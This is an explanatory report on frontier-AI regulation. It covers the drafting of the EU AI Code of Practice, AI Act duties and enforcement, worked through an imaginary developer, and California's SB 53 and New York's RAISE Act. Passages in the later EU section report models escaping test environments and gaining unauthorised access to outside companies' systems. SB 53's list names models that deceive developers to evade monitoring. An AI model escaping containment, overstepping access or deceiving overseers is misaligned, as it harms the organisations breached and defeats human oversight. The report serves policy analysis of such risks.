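The final code, which came out after the investigation, partly reversed the earlier changes. It dropped the optional tier, and it requires signatories to consider risks beyond the four named ones, including child sexual abuse material. Civil society groups had complained in an open letter about the third draft's treatment of such material, so the change gives some support to the argument that outsiders notice what drafters miss. Discrimination did not return to the list of named risks, and Torchio and Goodger want the next revision to add it.

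### The Commission's and the companies' answers

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which states that developers attended dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation" because they are the code's "main addressees". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared.

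Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the headcount. The two complaints can both be true, since a company can be outnumbered in a meeting of hundreds and still have far more influence through a workshop of about thirty.

The better defence of the workshops is that the people who must comply have the technical knowledge. Microsoft's comments on the third draft show what this can mean in practice. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which Germany's Lobbyregister (2025) records Microsoft sending to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, the company objected to a duty to submit an early assessment of a model's risks and planned safeguards. The assessment would fall due four weeks after the developer first notified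 the AI Office of the model. Microsoft pointed out that training would usually still be under way, so the developer would have to describe risks that it had not yet measured. Few people outside a laboratory would have spotted this. (A regulator might still want an early forecast, knowing that it would be rough.)

Developers' technical knowledge justifies asking them a lot of questions, but it doesn't explain why other participants could not read the minutes, or settle how much risk the public should accept. Microsoft's paper combines points about training schedules with a request that the drafters take harmful manipulation off the list of named risks, partly because the danger depends on the products that people build with a model. Campaigners against disinformation could have disputed that if they had been in the workshops.

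The investigation also raised doubts about the consultants who helped run the process. The Commission had hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, and sources said these consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Accenture owned Intellera, and the Centre counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the two campaign groups planned a complaint to the European Ombudsman over these ties. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view.

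### One requirement through four versions

The rule on external evaluation is a good case for studying who influenced the code, because the chairs published their reasons for changing it.

The AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed that signatories "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or other outside evaluators. The drafters were unsure about this and asked participants when such testing might be counterproductive, who would be a suitable evaluator, and how the code should account for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

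The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues), published in December 2024, narrowed the duty to use outside assessors. A developer would need them for a particular risk if it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than those already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could assess the risk internally and explain why.

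A note beneath the text summarises the comments that led to this. Some groups had asked for stricter requirements, while others wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary. Developers said the field was too young and feared the rule would become a system of pre-approval. The chairs responded with the conditions and the fallback. They also clarified that developers could disagree with the assessors and that the results were due only when the model went on sale. All sides had asked who would count as a qualified assessor, so the chairs added criteria for expertise, security and independence. Few people had objected to testing after release, and the chairs expanded that part to describe a safe harbour, the protection researchers had requested in their open letter nine months earlier.

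Industry kept pushing against mandatory external assessments. An unsigned lobby paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned that they could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. The third draft kept them anyway, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that it had become harder for companies to exempt themselves, even as other safeguards weakened. Microsoft then asked the drafters to encourage external assessments instead of requiring them, and only where there was extra risk, the developer lacked in-house expertise, and an assessor was available. Under the second draft, either of the first two conditions had been enough to trigger an assessment. A large developer that employs its own specialists would rarely have met all three of Microsoft's conditions.

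Microsoft did not get what it asked for. The online encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the final code requires outside evaluators, with two exemptions. The first covers models that are "similarly safe" to ones that already comply. Torchio and Goodger expect this exemption to matter less than it seems, because companies like to present each new release as different from the last. The second covers developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, and the chairs included it in response to complaints about the young field. The final code also kept harmful manipulation on its list of named risks, but it dropped the early assessments that Microsoft had objected to.

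On this provision, developers won exceptions, but their opponents kept the duty itself. A fair negotiation would produce roughly that result, so the claim that companies simply captured the process is too strong. However, experts from the working groups told Torchio and Goodger, or said publicly, that transparency declined sharply late in the process, around the time of the third draft. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) allege that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until that year, so he was well placed to hear of this, but the article does not name the companies or its source.

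### What broad participation costs

The code was due on 2 May 2025 and appeared ten weeks late, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Reading hundreds of submissions three times over must account for some of the delay, but during the same months the American government was also lobbying against the code, and companies were pressing the Commission to postpone the Act itself. Many participants thought the process was too fast. Chatham House notes that some who praised its inclusivity still found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. Speakers sometimes had to apply for a slot before they had seen the document under discussion.

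These pressures affect small organisations most. A source at a nonprofit told the investigators that big technology companies have more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow everything. Inviting more groups does not fix this shortage of staff, and adding meetings can make it worse.

Participants with little influence also face a dilemma: if they stay, the organisers can cite their presence as proof of broad support for the text, but if they leave, nobody argues for the minimum they care about. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the code would become weaker without them.

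Industry also questioned the code's legitimacy. The unsigned lobby paper accused the drafters of reviving ideas that lawmakers had debated and rejected. External testing is arguably an example, since the Act had left that choice to developers. Critics on the other side found places where the code required less than the Act. According to the European Ombudsman, a member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to excuse some developers from recording energy use, and the Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026. It is hard to say who should answer for a mistake when independent experts write the text and the Commission cannot amend it.

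The most serious problem, though, is that signing was voluntary. Meta announced in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials came to measure the code's success by the number of big companies that signed, which let the companies use refusal as a threat. A civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without them. Adding more participants can't offset this, because they have nothing comparable to withhold. Nemitz and Oueslati propose that the Commission be ready to adopt the code by implementing act, with or without signatures. The threat was always weaker than it looked, because companies that want to sell in Europe must comply with the Act anyway.

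Other remedies concern procedure. Torchio and Goodger, who think the Commission ran most of the process skilfully, want it to set official rules before it starts another code, with more transparency and fairer representation of interests. The second draft's notes on its changes are a good model, because participants could learn from a few paragraphs per provision which objections had counted and why. Similar notes on the final text would have done a lot to allay the suspicion about its last four months. Publishing the participant list and the workshop minutes would have taken even less effort.

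Paying small organisations for their time would address the shortage of staff more directly. But a group that depends on the Commission's money may hesitate to embarrass it, and someone would have to decide which groups deserve funding. A fund run independently of the AI Office could reduce the first problem but not the second.

The dispute now extends to the technical standards meant to replace the code. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* reports that a civil society organisation has complained about secrecy and unequal representation there too, and that the Ombudswoman has asked the Commission to say who sits in the drafting group.

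## August 2025–2026: What European law requires and how it is enforced

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. For the next year the AI Office could ask developers for information but could not make them answer. It gained formal powers on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. By early December it had sent formal questions to developers but had not opened a case against any of them.

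### Two layers of duties

Article 53 covers every developer of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the criteria in its guidelines for identifying such a model are training compute above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. That compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, so Article 53 applies to many more companies than the systemic-risk rules do.

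The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties. A developer must document the model's training, testing and test results, and give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers that release a model and its weights openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

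Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, whether or not the developer releases the weights. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. They must also notify the Commission that they are developing such a model.

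Article 55 is less than a page long and leaves the details to the code. Companies that sign the code may use it to demonstrate compliance, but the Act grants a formal presumption of compliance only to companies that meet European technical standards, which CEN and CENELEC are still writing.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the code. xAI signed the safety and security chapter. Meta, the best-known company to refuse, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Act doesn't define "adequate", so Meta has to make its own case that its testing, incident reporting and security satisfy Article 55. It can replace a measure it considers pointless with something as good. But the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the code should expect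 more frequent and more detailed requests for information, and it promises signatories greater trust. Officials will probably also judge Meta's alternative by comparing it with the code, which would make the code less voluntary in practice.

### One model from training to release

Tarn, the imaginary developer, used 9 × 10^25 operations to train its model, which puts the model well above the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose Tarn has signed the code. Under the European Commission's safety chapter, it must finish its safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

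The framework must divide each of the four named risks into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what Tarn's model has reached. The tiers must also be measurable, so undefined words like "severe", which are common in the Seoul frameworks, would not be enough. For biological weapons, Tarn might define a tier by how much of a laboratory procedure a novice can complete with the model's help. Tarn must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Whenever Tarn changes its framework, it must record how and why.

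While training the model, Tarn runs light automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a given amount. Before release, Tarn carries out a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, works out scenarios in which they could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests have underestimated the model or someone gets round the safeguards. If the risks are too high, Tarn must add safeguards and assess the model again before going further.

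Tarn therefore writes the criteria, runs most of the tests and makes the decision. The code sets no maximum probability of disaster, and the AI Office does not approve models before release. Tarn must still write down its reasoning for a regulator who can challenge it later. This requirement can constrain a careless company, but that depends on the regulator having the staff and skill to find flaws in a long technical argument.

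Tarn sets out its reasoning in the model report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must include all test results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples let a reader see whether the model failed a task or whether, say, a software bug stopped it halfway. Tarn must also describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. It may redact only what national security law requires it to.

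Tarn can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it has to send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the wider risks. The interim version does not have to include the test results or outside evaluators' reports. For up to three weeks after the public starts using the model, the AI Office may therefore have Tarn's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

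### When a developer needs outside evaluators

Tarn must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, on top of its own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies.

The exemption for a "similarly safe or safer" model depends on a comparison with a reference model. Suppose Tarn later releases a smaller and cheaper version of its model. To qualify on biological weapons, the smaller model must score no higher than the original on benchmarks of general ability and of dangerous biological ability, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. Tarn must not foresee the smaller model causing harm in any materially different way from the original, or know of any other difference that would make it more dangerous. The original can serve as the reference because Tarn has assessed it in full, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its model report.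 Tarn couldn't use a rival's closed model as the reference because it would lack the required access to the model's weights and other details.

This is reasonable for small versions of models that outsiders have already tested, and a much stronger successor should fail the benchmark condition. The weak point is that Tarn makes the comparison itself, using benchmarks that the code allows to be "light-weight" and that may miss a new skill. A model released before the code came out can also serve as a reference even if it never went through the full assessment, as long as there is no other reason to think it unsafe. This loophole matters less each year, as the gap in capability between new frontier models and those from early 2025 grows.

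The exemption covers duties other than testing before release. Tarn need not publish a summary of the model report for an exempt model or give outsiders free access to the model for research on the exempted risk. Tarn must still justify the exemption in its report to the AI Office.

The other exemption applies when Tarn looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint one, it must treat the missing tests as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The code doesn't specify how much weight to give the missing tests, so a company could acknowledge the uncertainty in a sentence and proceed. According to Christoph, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models,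 so companies may well need this exemption.

Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. Tarn owes them the same resources as its own testing teams:

- **Access** to the model, including, where appropriate, its chains of thought, logits, internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards
- **Information** such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and earlier test results
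- **Computing power and engineering help**, enough to run tests at length, repeat them and fix bugs that make the model look weaker than it is
- **Time** to design, run and analyse the tests, for which the code recommends at least 20 business days in most cases

Twenty business days is four weeks, so if Tarn also keeps a public call open for four weeks, it has to start at least eight weeks before it wants the results, or earlier if the contract takes time to negotiate. A company that releases a new model every few months would do better to keep evaluators under a standing agreement, but a long commercial relationship could undermine the financial independence the code requires of evaluators.

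These provisions repeatedly use the terms "adequate" and "as appropriate", so Tarn and its evaluators could disagree about whether, for example, testing for cyberattacks requires access to activations. Tarn may cite the risk of model theft when deciding how much access to give. The evaluators cannot block the release, but Tarn must include any available reports from them in the model report, subject to confidentiality agreements, and explain whether their findings influenced its release decision.

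After release, Tarn must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Tarn may not sue them or suspend their accounts for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This protection is narrower than the safe harbour researchers requested in 2024, because Tarn decides the criteria for which evaluators qualify.

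### Updates and incident reports

Tarn has to update the model report when something seriously weakens its case that the model is safe. This could be a serious incident, a near miss, or a new testing method that shows the old results were wrong. If Tarn changes the model in a way that weakens the case, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a stronger model in less than a month.

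Incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

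The deadlines also apply when a developer has good reason to suspect the link but has not confirmed it. If an agent running on Tarn's model broke into a hospital's network and a patient died, the report on the break-in would be due five days before the report on the death. The earlier deadline makes sense because an intrusion may still be spreading, while it can take time to establish why a patient died.

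The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what Tarn is doing about it. An analysis of the root cause can come later. Tarn must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. The code does not require anyone to publish the reports.

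### What the AI Office can do

Christoph describes the AI Office's powers as three steps. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would do little about weights that people have already downloaded. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of ordering measures, much as it does in competition cases.

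The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) gives the Commission broad powers to evaluate models. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try. When it chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert whom they consider unqualified or biased.

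Under the same regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. It needs only an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer has broken the law. If the Commission later plans a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing to provide information or access. But the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) applies the 3% maximum to those refusals too. This is the better reading because Article 101 sets a single maximum for all the offences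 it lists.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that supports the AI Office and first met shortly before the powers took effect. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a further selection procedure. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, as the chairs of the code's safety chapter had recommended.

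The chairs had also asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, faster recruitment and higher pay for technical experts. A week before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. A team of that size could probably investigate one or two companies thoroughly, but it would struggle to check every model report, let alone match the developers' own testing teams. The Scientific Panel can add expertise, but it doesn't replace full-time staff who follow the same company for years.

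### From private dialogue to formal questions

The law firm WSGR reports that the AI Office, even with its new powers, calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool for checking compliance and clearing up questions. It expects these dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify, with formal powers in reserve for when they fail. This approach makes sense for new rules that rely on vague words like "adequate". Engineers may also explain a problem more frankly in a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have drafted for a possible court case. But outsiders cannot tell whether a dialogue fixed a problem or only delayed action on it.

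The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, found the supervision up to then very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She would not name the recipients. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores such a request gets a second one and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

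The summer's incidents had increased the pressure to act. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. Anthropic disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Google reported a similar case in September.

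The Commission's tone hardened that month. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "it is high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests may be the same ones Virkkunen described in August, since they cover the same subjects.

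On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 6 December, the Commission was still "assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

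Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts doubtful about how far the Commission's powers extend when a model escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a literal reading, the rules don't cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, however much damage it does. But Article 55 tells developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and the code covers a model's whole life, including the theft of unreleased weights. Those provisions would achieve very little if duties began only at release. The Commission's position would be easier to defend in a case where the model, or a close version of it, was already on the market in Europe.

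### How much reaches the public

Most of the information that European law requires from developers goes only to the AI Office. The Act itself requires them to publish only the summary of training content, and Euractiv reports that many have published either no summary or one with little detail. Signatories of the code must publish shortened versions of their framework and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Tarn makes the initial judgement, and it has an obvious interest in finding publication unnecessary.

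Confidentiality protects dangerous details and trade secrets, and it probably also makes the reports more candid. If Tarn knew that competitors and journalists would read them, it would write less and have lawyers rewrite the rest.

A frank report is useful only if the regulator reads it closely and acts on it, and nobody outside can check whether it does. The public learned about the summer's escapes because the companies chose to disclose them. The main exception to this secrecy is the independent evaluators who get access to a model after release, because they can publish what they find. However, the developer chooses these evaluators, and they may not see its full case for the model's safety.

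There is much less reason to keep information secret when it would help neither attackers nor competitors. The AI Office could publish how many model reports it has received, how often developers claimed each exemption from external evaluation, and how many incidents they reported in each category. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, but these totals would reveal very little about any one company.

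## September–December 2025: California and New York require disclosure without mandatory audits

California enacted the first state law on the safety of frontier models, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents. Earlier bills in both states would also have made developers hire an outside auditor, but legislators removed that requirement before the final votes.

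### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely before training it. Before releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not have released any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

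An outside auditor would have checked every year whether the developer had complied. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards. A developer whose model caused a death, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He wanted rules based on evidence of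 how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The message does not mention the bill's audit requirement.

Newsom's objection to how SB 1047 used size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 also selects developers by size, using training compute and revenue, so it too misses small, specialised models. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the veto message against SB 53 for this reason. The two bills differ much more in their requirements. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no ban on dangerous releases, no shutdown requirement and no new board.

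### Disclosure as a source of evidence

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to study how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. It published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. People usually summarise the report's approach as "trust but verify".

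Legislators risked passing useless or unnecessary rules if they acted on thin evidence, and acting too late if they waited for strong evidence. The working group proposed using the law to produce the evidence, by making developers disclose what they find out about their models. Incident reports would add information about what goes wrong once people use the models. Later rules could then draw on evidence that nobody had in 2024. The group cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a cautionary example.

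This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, because the information is useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. But it depends on harm building up gradually enough for legislators to learn from the early cases, and on developers disclosing accurate and reasonably complete information.

The working group recognised the second problem and called third-party risk assessment "essential" for a fuller picture than developers alone can give, in passages quoted in the committee's July analysis. Outsiders are numerous, come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and have no commercial ties to the developer.

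Both sides of the audit debate could therefore cite the report. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure instead of prescriptive technical mandates. The committee argued that the same principle required independent auditors, since no teacher would let students grade their own exams. The committee's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "verify", because a published claim is hard to check without the records behind it. But the report's points about large numbers and varied backgrounds are a better argument for letting many researchers test a model than for hiring one audit firm.

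### What SB 53 requires

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the enacted text, which took effect on 1 January 2026. If extra reinforcement learning has taken Tarn's model over the state compute threshold and Tarn earned $600 million last year, Tarn is a large frontier developer.

Tarn must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews both its assessments and its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incidents, internal governance, and the risks of Tarn's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. It must explain how Tarn draws on recognised standards and when Tarn will update the framework. Tarn must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days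 of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

Tarn must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Any frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. As a large developer, Tarn must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

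The July version of the bill would have required Tarn to disclose how long outside evaluators had with the model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits Tarn had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public. Under the enacted law, Tarn can report that a laboratory tested its model without disclosing that the laboratory had three days and needed permission to publish.

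Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, Tarn must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are confidential, whereas the July version would have made Tarn publish the assessments. Business groups still objected that the state would collect material that hackers and foreign adversaries would want to steal.

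Tarn has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
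- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copied Tarn's weights but had not yet used them, Tarn would not have to report the theft to California, although the European code would give it five days to do so. The July version covered theft without injury. Its narrower replacement spares the state some trivial reports, but an early warning system should catch the theft of a frontier model.

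Whistleblower protection is also narrow, covering only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, Tarn must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Tarn must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

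An engineer on another team is protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that break no law. The final bill also dropped protection for contractors, including outside red-teamers and auditors, as the committee noted in its second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from September.

Tarn may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator can then check whether a redaction protected legitimate secrets or just hid something embarrassing.

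Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a company with lower revenue must publish and report but faces no fine under that clause. For Tarn, $1 million is about 0.17% of annual revenue.

### A broken promise and a weak one

Tarn writes its own rules in its framework, and SB 53 requires it to "implement" and "comply with" them. The law does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is too much. The Seoul commitments asked companies for similar documents, but nobody could fine a company for ignoring its document.

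Suppose Tarn's framework states that outside biologists will have four weeks to test every new model before release. A rival announces a launch, and Tarn gives the biologists one week. Tarn has broken its framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million. If Tarn's transparency report claims that the biologists had the full four weeks, that is a second violation, because the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance. (There is an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would not help Tarn here.)

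If the framework had stated only that Tarn "assesses biological risk as appropriate and may consult outside experts", Tarn could give the biologists the same week with the same model, report this truthfully, and break no promise. The public would be no safer than in the first case. The Attorney General could argue that the sentence is too vague to describe how Tarn assesses risk. But the law requires Tarn to describe only how it "approaches" each topic, and the committee stresses in its analyses that the bill prescribes no particular standards.

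A cautious lawyer would therefore advise Tarn to delete the four weeks. Even when frameworks were voluntary, many relied on phrases like "may consider", and legal liability gives companies another reason to use such wording. On a plain reading, Tarn could also weaken a promise the day before a release and publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change up to 30 days later.

Several things limit this incentive. Companies had published detailed promises before the law, and withdrawing one now requires a public explanation. A developer that has signed the European code must define measurable risk tiers anyway, and keeping a second, vaguer framework for California would look bad. A company that would barely notice a $1 million fine has little reason to rewrite its safety plan to avoid it, though the cost and publicity of a lawsuit may matter more.

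Business groups defended looser wording in a July letter. They argued that publishing a safeguard should not stop a company from switching to a better one. They also compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting its camera locations online. That comparison is fair for the practices that protect model weights, where the law allows redactions. The worry about outdated safeguards is weaker, because a developer can change its framework at any time if it explains why.

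The July version of SB 53 included two protections against vagueness that the enacted law lacks. It would have required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail" and auditors to report any part too unclear for them to judge compliance.

### New York's changes to the Californian model

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York soon used it as one, though its legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's final print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million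 for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, negotiated a compromise, and Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to competing pressure from the technology industry and from sponsors who wanted stronger rules. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January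 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

*A. 9449*, the New York State Assembly's bill for these amendments, copies most of California's definitions and duties, often word for word. It drops the ban on dangerous deployments and has no whistleblower provisions, but it goes further than California in other ways.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
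|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident has occurred |
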